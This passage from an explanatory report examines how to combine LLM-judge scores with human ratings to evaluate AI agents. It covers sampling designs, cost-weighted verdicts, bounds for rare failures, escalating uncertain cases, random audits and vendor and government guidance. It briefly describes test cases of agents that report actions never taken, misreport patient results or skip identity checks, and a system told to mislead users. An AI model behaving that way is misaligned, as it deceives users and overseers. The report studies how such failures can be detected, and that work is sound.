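The number of human ratings, n, never falls below n* × (1 − R²), which is 60 here, however many outputs the judge scores. The first few hundred model ratings save the most human ratings. Going from 2,000 to 20,000 model ratings saves four more human ratings, but the extra model ratings cost more than those four. The rule of Angelopoulos and colleagues, applied to a rescaled judge of this quality, gives a share of 2.9% for people to rate, close to the 3.2% in the row for 2,000.

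An R² of 0.7 is hard to reach. For pass-or-fail verdicts, a judge that is no more accurate than the system it scores can't explain more than half of the variance, so at least 100 human ratings would be necessary. With a weak judge, more model ratings barely reduce the number of human ratings needed. If R² is 0.1 and the target is the precision of 100 human ratings, doubling the model ratings from 200 to 400 lowers the human ratings needed from 95 to 92. With an R² of 0.8, the same doubling lowers them from 33 to 25.

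The team has to estimate R² from a pilot, and a small pilot can easily overestimate it. If the shop plans for 0.7 and the true value is 0.5, its 65 human and 2,000 model ratings give only the precision of about 126 human ratings instead of 200. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low value or checking a range of them. The formula, like the other corrections, assumes that the human ratings are correct.

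### Balancing two kinds of uncertainty

Landesberg and Narayan give a square-root law that covers any estimate whose variance has two separate parts. One part, a/n, shrinks as the judge scores more outputs. The other, b/m, shrinks as the team buys more trusted labels. The cheapest ratio of labels to judged outputs is

m / n = √(c_J / c_H) × √(b / a)

One more label lowers the variance by roughly b/m², and one more judged output lowers it by roughly a/n². A budget is well spent when an extra dollar lowers the variance by the same amount whether it goes to labels or judged outputs, and that condition gives the square-root law. Choi and colleagues found the same square root of the price ratio for the Rogan–Gladen correction.

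The law implies that, at the best ratio, the labels' share of the total variance equals their share of the spending. A team can therefore check its ratio without algebra by comparing the two shares. If labels account for most of the variance but little of the spending, the team should buy more of them.

Landesberg and Narayan applied this law to their own experiment, in which five systems answered 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge, and GPT-5, at about 16 times the price, supplied the trusted labels in place of people. With 1,000 prompts and 50 labels, the labels took about 44% of the money but accounted for about 90% of the variance. Under the law, the best share of outputs to label was 17%, but they had labelled 5%.

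Labeling 5% of the outputs was still enough to rank the systems. With 5,000 prompts, the method ordered 99% of system pairs correctly and cost $4.05, compared with $55 for GPT-5 labels on every output. Ranking was fairly easy here because one of the five systems was told to confuse and mislead users. Across all the sample sizes and label shares tested, the method ordered 94% of pairs correctly.

The 17% share depends on their prices. If a label cost $5 and a judge's verdict $0.01, a ratio of 500 to 1, the same variances would give a share of 3%. The share rises when several systems use one calibration set, because the cost of judging grows with each system while the cost of labeling stays the same. For five systems, it rises by a factor of √5, from 17% to 38%. But with a shared set, the calibrated judge overrated the misleading system by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

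### Repeated and competing judges

A team can also pay to ask the judge more than once, since many judges give the same output a different score each time. Saha and colleagues' method has the judge score every output a few times, estimates how much each output's scores vary, and then uses the remaining calls on the outputs whose scores vary most. On HelpSteer2, a set of rated chatbot answers, it reached the same worst-case error as the closest practical alternatives with about half as many calls.

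When several judges are available at different prices, *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that each output's budget should go to the judge with the lowest product of price and variance for that output. Suppose one judge costs $0.01 per call and has a variance of 4 on some reply, while another costs $0.05 and has a variance of 1. The products are 0.04 and 0.05, so the budget should go to the cheaper judge. Five calls to it cost the same as one call to the other, and their average has a variance of 0.8, compared with 1.

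Both methods rely on a judge's scores averaging out to the right answer over enough repeated ratings. They reduce random variation but not consistent bias, so they can't replace human ratings.

### Where people should look

A human rating adds information only to the extent that the model judge could not have predicted it. If the judge is nearly always right about whether a reply mentions a delivery date, the gap between the human's score and the judge's is almost always zero, and a few ratings are enough to confirm that. When the judge is often wrong, as it may be about tone, the gaps vary a lot and the team needs many ratings to estimate their average.

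Kim gives an example with two groups of 500 outputs each, where the judge explains 80% of the variance in human ratings in the first group and 30% in the second. To match the precision of 200 human ratings, people need to rate at least 33 outputs from the first group and 61 from the second, or 94 in total. A skewed plan needs 195, with 150 from the first group and 45 from the second. That comparison exaggerates the benefit of careful planning, because by Kim's formula, rating the same share of both groups would take only about 101 ratings. In Kim's other comparisons, splitting the ratings well saves up to 12.9% over using the same share when the judge explains 80% of the variance in one group and 10% in the other, but just over 2% when it explains 60% and 30%.

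The shop can also form groups from the judge's own verdicts. In the earlier example of the new support agent, the judge passed 60% of the replies, of which 75% were good, and failed 40%, of which 12.5% were good. Instead of drawing 200 replies at random, the shop draws 120 from those the judge passed and 80 from those it failed. It then averages the human ratings in each group and combines the averages with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The margin of error falls from 6.9 points to 5.5, the same as the tuned prediction-powered estimate achieved with this judge. This method, called stratified sampling, needs no formula for correcting the judge, because its verdicts only determine each reply's group.

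Active sampling goes further and gives each output its own chance of a human rating. In the version by Angelopoulos and colleagues, the chance is proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on that output, and people rate every output above a certain level of uncertainty. If the judge is 60% sure about one reply and 95% sure about another, and its confidence is accurate, people should rate replies like the first about 2.2 times as often. The team then has to give each of those ratings proportionally less weight, or the difficult replies would distort the average. (Sending a risky reply to a person before it goes out is a different matter, because the aim there is to get that one reply right.)

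Angelopoulos and colleagues tested active sampling on comparisons between GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 from Chatbot Arena. It matched the error of using the expensive rater alone with about 40% of the budget, or about 50% on a version with only the easiest and hardest comparisons. The expensive rater was another model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, so the cheap judge may have predicted its ratings better than it would have predicted people's. On a question-answering dataset with real human labels, active sampling was only slightly better than sending people a fixed share at random, because the judge's uncertainty estimates were too poor to show where it was wrong.

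### Whether active sampling is worth the trouble

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, compared simple and elaborate ways of using a judge's scores when people rate about a quarter of the outputs. The simple method sorts the outputs into ten bins by the judge's score, has people rate the same share of each bin, and averages the bins' mean human ratings, weighted by bin size. On three sets of human preferences, this reduced the squared error by 7% to 38% compared with sampling that ignored the scores. It also cut the error by more than half for a majority of the 19 systems tested that answer questions and cite evidence.

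Correcting the binned estimate with the judge's scores helped much less. Even with the best possible weights for each bin, it could reduce the error by only another 1% to 5%, because the bins already captured most of the information in the scores, as the two groups did in the shop's example.

Moving human ratings towards the bins where the judge seemed uncertain lowered the error for 13 of the 19 systems, by up to 49.5%, but raised it by 71.7% for one of the others. In that system's top bin, the judge's scores were almost all close to 1, so the method cut the human ratings there from 25 to five, even though people had approved only 77% of those answers. This kind of overconfidence was common. When Liu and colleagues made the judges' probabilities more extreme, the error rose in 26 of 27 cases, and when they made them more moderate, it fell in 20.

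The choice of baseline can make active sampling look better than it is. An active method that Liu and colleagues adapted beat random sampling for 18 of the 19 systems, but it beat the simple bins for only four. A team also has to count the labels it collects to learn where the judge is weak towards its budget. Angelopoulos and colleagues used 200 labels for this when they had no related data. The shop needs only 249 human ratings with its 15% judge, so collecting 200 labels first would use most of its budget before it knew where to direct the rest.

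Proportional sampling from groups also did well in other studies. Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix (2026), in *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes*, had ChatGPT score 5,294 essays and used human scores for 30% of them. Proportional sampling lowered the variance by 16% compared with simple random sampling, and the best possible allocation lowered it by 19%. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by the model's stated confidence and drew 200 labels. The typical error was 2.46 points with proportional sampling and 2.41 with the best allocation. A simple random sample would give about 2.8. The error rose to 4.56 when every group got the same number of labels, because most answers were in one high-confidence group, which then got too few.

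A team should start with bins and proportional sampling, and move ratings towards uncertain bins only if earlier human ratings show that the judge's uncertainty is realistic. The number of bins should suit the budget. Liu and colleagues had 100 labels for four types of task. Ten bins per type made 40 groups, 30 of which got only two labels each, and they found that five bins per type worked better.

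## How should the cost of a wrong verdict change the choice?

The budget rules for average scores count all mistakes equally, but when the shop decides whether to send a particular reply, some mistakes do far more harm than others. The stakes of an evaluation are the expected loss from its wrong verdicts, which is how often each kind of error happens times the loss it causes, summed over all kinds.

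If a share π of outputs is bad, the expected loss per output is

loss = π × (1 − q₀) × C_pass + (1 − π) × (1 − q₁) × C_block

where q₀ is the judge's specificity, q₁ is its sensitivity, C_pass is the cost of passing a bad output and C_block is the cost of blocking a good one. For the shop, blocking a good reply might cost $10 in delay and staff time, while passing a reply that helps a fraudster might cost $1,000.

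Both costs depend on whether anyone can undo the harm. The shop can correct a wrong delivery date the next day, so it can find those errors afterwards, from complaints or a weekly sample. It may never recover money paid to a fraudster, so it has to check for fraud before paying. Making an action reversible is sometimes easier than improving the judge. For example, the shop could hold every refund for an hour so that staff can cancel a wrong one.

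### A worked example

Suppose 1% of 10,000 outputs are dangerous. The judge catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Judge passes | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

This judge is right about 95% of the time. A judge that passed everything would be right 99% of the time, but its mistakes would cost the shop $100,000, compared with $14,950 for this judge.

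At $5 per output, people can read the 585 flagged outputs for $2,925, or $32.50 for each dangerous one they confirm. Reading them also saves the $4,950 the shop would lose by blocking the 495 harmless ones. Reading the other 9,415 costs about $47,000 and finds at most 10 more dangerous outputs, so it pays only if each missed case costs more than about $4,700, even if the readers never make a mistake. If they catch only half of the dangerous outputs they read, the break-even cost doubles to about $9,400 per missed case.

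The average cost of human review can hide this. Without a judge, reading all 10,000 outputs would cost $500 per dangerous one found, which looks worthwhile if each does $1,000 of harm. But once the judge has found the first 90, finding the last 10 by human review costs $4,700 each. The team can use this calculation without putting an exact price on harm, because it only has to decide whether a missed case is worse than a $4,700 loss. That is probably easy to decide for both a mistaken $80 refund and a fatal dose of medicine.

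The costs should also determine how readily the judge flags an output. If the judge gives a reliable probability p that an output is bad, blocking is cheaper than passing when

p > C_block / (C_block + C_pass)

With costs of $10 and $1,000, the cutoff is about 1%, so the judge should flag many outputs that are probably fine.

Choosing the judge that agrees most with people can mean rejecting the one that catches the most errors. Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, tested six models on German hospital documents. In one task, the judges caught between 13% and 90% of the clinical errors in letters to patients, depending on the model and prompt. The setup that caught the most had the lowest chance-corrected agreement with experts, 0.52 compared with a median of about 0.84. Most passages presumably contained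 no error, so a judge that rarely flagged anything agreed with the experts most of the time. Pakull and colleagues recommend setting standards for judges by how their errors would change decisions.

### Rare failures

When failures are rare, most flags can be false alarms. In the example, only 90 of 585 flags (15%) are correct. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) estimated this share for real judges. The study copied correct records of AI agents working in a simulated hospital system and inserted one known error, such as a tenfold dose, into each copy. If 1% of records contained an error, only 25% of the best judge's flags would be correct; if 5% did, 63% would be.

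Human review has a different difficulty, which is that a random sample may contain no failures at all. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of finding none in n random reviews is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

| Random reviews with no failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Cost at $5 each |
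|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | $500 |
| 300 | 1% | $1,500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $15,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | $150,000 |

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n. The bound also assumes that readers notice every failure. If they notice only half, the bound for zero observed failures doubles to 6/n.

A team that reads 100 replies and finds nothing wrong has shown only that fewer than about 3% are bad. That may be enough when checking tone, but a shop that sends 50,000 replies a day could still be sending up to about 1,500 dangerous ones.

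A judge is also hard to validate when failures are rare. A random calibration set of 200 outputs would contain about two dangerous ones, too few to estimate how many the judge catches. Inserting known errors, as Ghafouri did to make 416 faulty records, avoids the wait for natural ones, but artificial errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones agents make.

### Are judges worse where errors cost more?

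There is some evidence that they are. Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, compared GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with trained human raters on 242 customer-service conversations by voice. One measure was the share of irreversible actions, such as cancellations and charges, that the agent took only after the customer had explicitly confirmed them. Another was how consistently the agent asked for confirmation when it needed to. Here are the average scores on those two measures and on efficiency, which compares the number of turns the agent took with the ideal number:

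| | People | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom: confirmed irreversible actions | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Telecom: asked when necessary | 0.86 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Telecom: efficiency | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Retail: confirmed irreversible actions | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Retail: asked when necessary | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Retail: efficiency | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

In telecom, the two safety measures had the widest gaps. The judges were harsher than people, so their errors would mostly be false alarms. Singh and colleagues describe people as stricter about safety, but by their own definitions a high score means that the agent behaved safely, and people gave the higher scores. The judges may have been harsher partly because agents sometimes handed a risky case, such as a locked SIM card, to a human colleague. The judges sometimes treated this as a failure to finish the task, even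 though it is the safe thing to do.

All three raters gave high safety scores in telecom, so the gap there doesn't depend on one unusual rater. In retail the safety gaps were smaller, and some other measures diverged more. The study compares averages rather than verdicts on the same conversation, so it can't show how many unsafe conversations the judges would have missed.

In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had AI systems work through 300 medical cases step by step, with only the information available at each point. A model judge rated every decision. Three annotators with clinical backgrounds also rated a sample of 1,372 decisions, and senior physicians settled the larger disagreements. Agreement between the judge and the resulting human ratings, measured by kappa, was 0.54 on whether the final diagnosis was acceptable, but only 0.21 on whether a decision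 could cause moderate or severe harm.

The judge called 50.0% of decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% under the human standard. Together with the kappa, these rates imply that the judge missed about 28% of the truly unsafe decisions and wrongly flagged about 43% of the others.

Part of the problem is that harm is hard for anyone to judge. When ten of the annotators rated the same 50 errors in a pilot, they agreed only slightly on whether the harm was at least moderate (kappa = 0.16).

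Model judges can also be too lenient. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026), four models answered medical questions after a program had deleted the second half of the user's last message. A safe answer would admit that information was missing or ask for it. On 50 answers, four model judges from leading companies rated between 66% and 84% suitably cautious, while two independent clinicians rated 52% and 70% that way. The cuts were crude, and 14 of the 33 shortened questions could still be answered. But the gap between the judges and the clinicians was wider on the questions that did lack important medical information.

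Other judges have done well on medical tasks. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* tested a judge built only to check answers to patients' questions about their surgery at two Mayo Clinic sites. It agreed with physicians on 93.1% of 1,285 exchanges, with a kappa of 0.85. But its specificity was 90.2%, so it still passed about one wrong answer in ten. *Artificial Authority*, a review of model judges in healthcare, describes one that scored summaries of patient records much as clinicians did, in 22 seconds instead of about 10 minutes.

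Severity alone doesn't make an error hard to detect. Ghafouri's judges caught the most severe errors more often than the milder ones, though nine of the 12 most severe were wrong doses, which are fairly easy to spot. The difficulty seems more likely to come from having to predict consequences or decide what an agent should have done but didn't, as many safety questions require. A team can't assume its judge will be too strict or too lenient, so it has to measure both error rates on its own task, separately for each criterion. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study in which the best of five judges matched clinicians on only some of 11 criteria.

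### Letting the judge defer

A model judge can give a verdict only when it is confident and escalate other cases to a stronger model or a person. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, showed how to set the required confidence so that the accepted verdicts agree with people at a chosen rate.

Their judges choose the better of two outputs. To measure a judge's confidence, the researchers prompt it up to five times, each time with a few examples of human preferences, as if it were imitating a different rater. The judge's confidence is the average probability of the winning answer, so it is low when the imitated raters disagree. Asking a model how sure it is works badly because models tend to be overconfident.

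The team then needs a calibration set, which had 500 pairs in the main experiments. The team starts with a very strict confidence threshold and loosens it step by step. At each step, it counts the accepted verdicts that contradict human judgments and calculates an upper bound on the true disagreement rate, using the same binomial reasoning that gives 3/n when there are no failures. It keeps the last threshold before the bound exceeds the limit.

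Suppose the shop will accept at most 15% disagreement between the judge and people, and 200 pairs clear some threshold. If the judge disagrees with people on 22 of those pairs (11%), the 90% upper bound on the disagreement rate is about 14%, so the threshold is acceptable. If it disagrees on 25 (12.5%), the bound is about 16%, so the threshold is too loose, even though the observed rate is below 15%.

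The guarantee has two parts. With a probability of at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration set,

P(judge agrees with people | judge is confident enough) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the allowed disagreement. Jung and colleagues set δ to 0.1, so about one calibration set in ten may yield a threshold that misses the target.

They arranged three judges in order of price, Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and passed a pair to the next one only when the cheaper judge wasn't confident. They repeated the experiment with 1,000 random splits of the data:

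| | Chatbot answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Target agreement | 85% | 90% |
| Share of pairs decided | 63.2% | 55.7% |
| Runs that met the target | 91.0% | 90.8% |
| Runs that met it with GPT-4 and no upper bound | 54.4% | 47.5% |
| Share of decided pairs that needed GPT-4 | 17.5% | 43.5% |

On the chatbot answers, the accepted verdicts agreed with people 85.8% of the time, compared with about 78% when GPT-4 decided every pair. But the judges left more than a third of the pairs undecided. If people rated those at $5 each, 10,000 pairs would still cost about $18,400. Imitating five raters also made the judging 2.8 times as expensive as asking GPT-4 once about every pair. With a single prompt per judge, the judging cost about two-thirds as much as asking GPT-4, and the judges still decided 60.9% of the pairs.

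People also agreed less on the undecided pairs, where 82% chose the majority answer, than on the decided ones, where 90% did. This supports the confidence measure, but it also means that one person's judgment may not settle an undecided pair.

### Newer methods

Several methods from 2026 use conformal prediction, which uses labelled examples to turn a model's uncertainty into a guarantee. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) shows the judge each pair of answers in both orders and averages the two probabilities. If the judge prefers whichever answer comes first, the average moves towards 50% and the judge defers.

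*SCOPE* permits a threshold only if the number of errors among the accepted calibration pairs, plus one, is at most α (the error limit) times the number of accepted pairs. With a limit of 15% and 200 accepted pairs, that allows 29 errors, while Jung and colleagues' method would reject a threshold with 25. *SCOPE* can allow more errors because its guarantee holds only on average over many calibration sets, so a team has less protection against an unlucky set. In tests with a 10% limit, the average error was 9.7% to 9.9%, and the method accepted up to 2.4 times as many verdicts as simpler approaches.

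A judge may also be unsure because it lacks a fact. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), the same three researchers let an uncertain judge search the web and try again before deferring. The judges were small models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, that decided whether short factual answers were correct. With a 20% limit on errors, searching raised the share of cases that one judge decided from 7% to 82%. Across all combinations of judge, question set and answering model, the judges decided 14% to 100% of cases at that limit, but only 0% to 21% at a 5% limit.

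Stronger judges would decide more cases, but every judge decides fewer as the limit gets stricter. Escalation therefore saves the least human work where the stakes are highest. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) tries to make escalation more useful by producing a shortlist that probably contains the answer people would choose, so that a person has fewer answers to compare when the judge can't reliably pick one.

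### When the judge is confident and wrong

Escalation can't catch a mistake that the judge makes with high confidence, because the case never reaches another reviewer. Some biases cause such mistakes, for example a strong preference for the first answer. Training shared by the judge and the model it grades can also cause them. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* warns that a GPT-based judge may give high scores to errors in GPT-written medical text because neither model can recognise them.

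Adding models helps only to some extent. In *From Debate to Decision* (2026), several models debated exam questions, and a conformal method referred a question to people if more than one answer remained plausible. It would have referred 81.9% of the cases where the models agreed on a wrong answer and accepted the other 18.1% as confident decisions. Ghafouri's panel of six judges was also only slightly better than its best member.

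The guarantees also protect poorly against rare dangerous outputs, because they limit only the overall share of wrong verdicts. In the worked example, a judge that confidently passes all 10,000 outputs is wrong on only 1% of them, so it meets a 5% limit while letting through every dangerous output.

A team that worries about dangerous outputs should instead set a limit on the share of dangerous outputs that the judge passes, and test the judge on dangerous outputs alone. If the judge catches all 60 in a representative sample, the 3/n bound puts its miss rate below 5%. Finding 60 by reading outputs at random would take about 6,000 reviews when 1% of outputs are dangerous, so most teams will have to collect them from past incidents or write them.

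All these guarantees also assume that new cases resemble the calibration set. Jung and colleagues' method still met its targets when the calibration and test pairs came from different chatbots, but that is little evidence that it would meet them on a new kind of fraud.

### Random audits of passed cases

People therefore need to read some of the outputs that the judge confidently passed. Reviewing only the flagged cases shows how many of the judge's warnings are false, but not how many dangerous outputs it misses. The sample has to be random. Kim notes that if the team sets each output's chance of human review, the team's estimate stays valid even when the judge is badly wrong. As in active sampling, the chances can differ, so the shop could read 5% of replies about payments and 0.5% of the rest.

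Suppose the team in the worked example audits 300 of the 9,415 passed outputs, for $1,500. Only about one in 940 is dangerous, so the audit will probably find none, which would show only that fewer than 1% of the passed outputs are dangerous. But if an update broke the judge so that it caught no dangerous outputs, about 1% of the passed outputs would be dangerous, and the audit would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one. An audit of this size can therefore reveal that a judge has stopped working, but it is too small to confirm that a good judge misses as few dangerous outputs as it seems to.

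Random checks are feasible at high volume. *Operationalising Multi-Dimensional Evaluation for Conversational Agents* (Kumar M, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a retailer whose model judge scores about 50,000 chatbot records a day. Four people labelled 12,980 of more than two million records (about 0.6%), drawn at random within groups. Each record got only one human label, so the retailer can't tell how often its raters would have disagreed.

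### Do high stakes always require people?

Human reviewers miss dangerous outputs too. Chen and colleagues cite a real deployment in which 67 of 115 harmful AI recommendations ended up in the final clinical records, so clinicians caught only 42%. They were treating patients, not auditing a model, and dedicated reviewers might do better. But if reviewers also caught only 42%, reading the passed outputs in the worked example would pay for itself only if each missed case cost more than about $11,300.

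A correct human verdict also does little good if it doesn't help the system fix its error. Chen and colleagues tested different kinds of feedback on 150 cases in which an AI system had made an error. When the system was told only that its decision had been rejected, it fixed the error 25% of the time. When the feedback explained the problem and the right action, it fixed 74%. But a new and unrelated safety problem appeared within the next two steps in 30% of the cases with an explanation, compared with 20% after a bare rejection. A reviewer of high-stakes decisions therefore needs time to explain the correction and then has to check what the system does next.

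For some of the most dangerous errors, code is safer than either people or a judge. Ghafouri compared a rule-based checker, which could look up the full patient record, with the majority verdict of six model judges:

| Inserted error | Number | Checker caught | Judges caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 100% | 95% |
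| Action reported but never taken | 60 | 100% | 90% |
| Laboratory result ignored | 60 | 100% | 85% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 30% | 100% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 0% | 100% |
| Patient's result misreported | 60 | 70% | 35% |

A rule that flagged a record if either the checker or a majority of judges objected to it caught 97% of the errors. The errors it missed were all misreported results. Some judges had noticed that the reported value contradicted the record but still called the case safe.

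One of the judges, a model with medical training, missed four of the nine doses that were ten times too high. A program that compares the dose with the permitted range isn't affected by fatigue or by a convincing explanation from the agent, but it checks only what someone has written into it. The benchmark's original grading program accepted all 38 records with a skipped laboratory check because it wasn't written to detect that omission. The comparison also favors the new checker, because Ghafouri's correct versions were all records that had already passed it, so it couldn't raise false alarms on them.

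The shop's program should likewise block any refund that breaks its rules on amount or identity, regardless of how the model judge rates the reply. People are most useful for decisions that could do lasting harm and can't be reduced to a rule, such as whether a patient is well enough to go home. Because clinicians agree poorly about harm, one person's approval is weak protection in such cases, and a second person's independent opinion may help more than another model judge.

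## What do published frameworks recommend, and how do they work in a deployment?

Most published frameworks recommend using code where a rule can decide the result, a model judge for the rest, and human ratings to check the judge. They differ on how much human rating a team needs, and most of their specific numbers come from experience rather than experiments.

### Which method to try first

In its guide from January 2026, the source of the refund test, Anthropic recommends code-based checks where possible and model judges where necessary or where a team needs flexibility. It suggests using people "judiciously" for extra validation. The mix depends on the kind of agent:

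| Agent | What code checks | What a model judge assesses |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Unit tests, known security and style faults | Code quality, use of tools, dealings with the user |
| Conversational | Final state, number of turns | Tone, clarity, use of the right policy |
| Research | Questions with one correct answer | Support for each claim, coverage, coherence |
| Computer use | Files, settings, databases, web pages | No specific role |

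Research agents need the most human involvement, because experts can disagree about whether a report is comprehensive and the facts it relies on keep changing. Anthropic therefore recommends frequently calibrating model judges of research against expert judgment.

Anthropic also advises developers to check what an agent produced instead of the steps it took, since agents often find valid approaches that nobody foresaw. This advice can't always apply to refunds, because an agent that pays the right customer without verifying their identity has still made a serious mistake. Anthropic's own sketch includes a check for identity verification.

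Anthropic's earlier documentation is much less favourable to human rating, which it marks "Avoid if possible". It advises developers to choose the fastest, most reliable and most scalable method, and to prefer many questions scored automatically to a few scored carefully by people.

Using more test questions reduces noise but not a judge's consistent errors. The shop's judge, for example, overrated the shop's new agent by 10 points. A random sample of 25 human ratings also has a typical error of 10 points, so a larger sample is typically more accurate than even a million uncorrected verdicts from that judge. More questions help more when comparing two versions of an agent, because the judge's errors may largely cancel.

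Developers want to avoid human rating because it costs much more than the alternatives. Commey estimates that scoring 1,000 outputs costs over $1,000 with people, $10 to $50 with a model judge and about a cent with exact matching. Commey puts the typical correlation between model judges and people at 0.70 to 0.85, based on an approximate summary of other studies. That range is optimistic for a new task, since GPT-4o averaged only 0.50 across the datasets that Bavaresco and colleagues tested.

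Official bodies are more cautious about automation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) brings together nine countries and the European Union. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to treat the decision to automate scoring as a separate step in the design. Otherwise they may end up measuring whatever a machine can score easily. The shop, for example, might count replies that mention a delivery date when it wanted to know whether customers understood what would happen next.

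Where a program can't verify the answer, NAAIMES recommends a model judge with a detailed rubric, validated against human judgments on a representative sample. It also asks evaluators to weigh rule-based checks against judges whose scores vary between runs. The guidance mainly covers tests of a model's abilities and leaves out assessments by experts. Agents are also outside its main scope, although many of the same practices apply to them.

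The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has not settled on a default evaluation method. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced draft guidance in January 2026, describes automated tests as particularly useful when time, expertise or money is short. NIST also asks the public there when such tests are more or less useful than other methods. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), also from NIST, announces a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own goals, and names no preferred kind of evaluator.

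Google gives different advice to different readers. Google Cloud's *Prompting for judge model customization* presents a judge model as a more scalable alternative to expensive human judges, while Google's guide for web developers, *Build an expert judge*, starts with human experts.

| Guidance | Where to start | Role of people | Numbers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | Code, then a judge | Calibration and extra validation | 20 to 50 test tasks |
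| Anthropic, earlier | Fastest reliable method | Avoid if possible | None |
| Google, for web developers | Expert labels, then a judge | Write the rubric and label outputs | 30 to 50 labels, kappa of at least 0.61 |
| Commey | Depends on the form of the output | Review a calibration set | 100 test examples |
| NAAIMES | Decide whether to automate | Validate the judge | None for human ratings |

The preference for code has some experimental support. *The Stability Trap* (2026) found that model judges checking whether outputs follow instructions can repeat the same verdict while their reasoning changes from run to run. It recommends using code for everything a program can verify.

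But code-based graders need checking too. Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench rose from 42% to 95% after Anthropic fixed faults in the test, including the grader that rejected "96.12", and gave the model a less restrictive setup. The new setup accounts for part of that rise, but a team that had trusted the original grader would have badly underestimated the model.

### How to check the judge

Google's guide for web developers uses the example of an app that writes mottos and chooses colours for companies. One to three experts write a rubric, label 30 to 50 outputs as pass or fail, and explain each verdict. They revise the rubric until the agreement between them, measured by kappa, reaches 0.61. The team then adjusts the model judge until it matches the experts well enough, and tests it on 15 to 20 new outputs.

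Google sets the judge's targets by which mistake is worse. For toxic mottos, it wants the judge to catch every one (a sensitivity of 100%) and accepts more false alarms. For mottos that merely don't suit the brand, it wants a balance between missed failures and false alarms.

That is a sensible way to set targets, but the samples are too small to show whether a judge meets them. If five of the 50 labelled mottos are toxic and the judge catches all five, it could still be missing up to 45% of toxic mottos in general. Google also recommends resampling the labelled outputs ten times to prove that a high score isn't luck, but resampling can't add toxic examples that the sample lacks.

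In October 2026, Google published a broader method for auditing judges. According to Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, it has three parts:

1. Have the judge score the same output several times. Large swings suggest that the rubric is ambiguous.
2. Compare its verdicts with those of experts, using a measure that corrects for chance.
3. Use several judges, with a separate one for each criterion and at least two different models on the same output.

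The second part has the best evidence. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from a group at the National University of Singapore, had 14 models judge feedback on 366 faulty programs by school students. The judges accepted more than 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the incorrect feedback. If 90% of outputs were good, a judge with those rates would be right about 89% of the time but have a kappa of only about 0.25.

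Stability is easier to achieve than accuracy. A judge that passes every output is perfectly stable, so a team can use a stability check to reject a judge but not to approve one.

The third part is the weakest. Google suggests that agreement between models can help a team notice when its evaluation gets worse, without immediate human review. But the 32 judges that Li and colleagues tested shared so many errors that they were only as useful as two to four people. Two models may therefore keep agreeing while both get worse. Anthropic also recommends a separate judge for each criterion. In the RAND tests, this helped a weak model but didn't reduce GPT-4.1's error.

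Google's list of biases includes a preference for longer answers, sensitivity to the order of answers and undue weight on formatting. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik measured these biases in five judge models and found that they vary greatly in size. Style bias, usually a preference for formatted text over plain prose, ranged from 0.10 to 0.76, while position bias never exceeded 0.04. Three of the models preferred longer answers, Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones and GPT-4o was almost neutral. Applying the same length correction to every judge would therefore make some of them worse.

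A more expensive judge may not help. In Soumik's tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 71.0% agreement at about $0.001 per verdict, while Claude Sonnet 4, with the same corrections, reached 69.5% at $0.015.

A team can also measure these biases during the evaluation. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) proposes a statistical model in which a score depends on whether a person or a model gave it, and on features such as the answer's length and which model wrote it. The team can then check, for example, whether the model judge favors longer answers more than people do, and get a margin of error for the difference.

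### How GDPval and HealthBench used experts

OpenAI used experts differently in two large evaluations. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a slide deck. For the 220 public tasks, professionals in the relevant occupation compared a model's work with another professional's without being told which was which. They could sometimes guess, because one of the models occasionally referred to itself by name.

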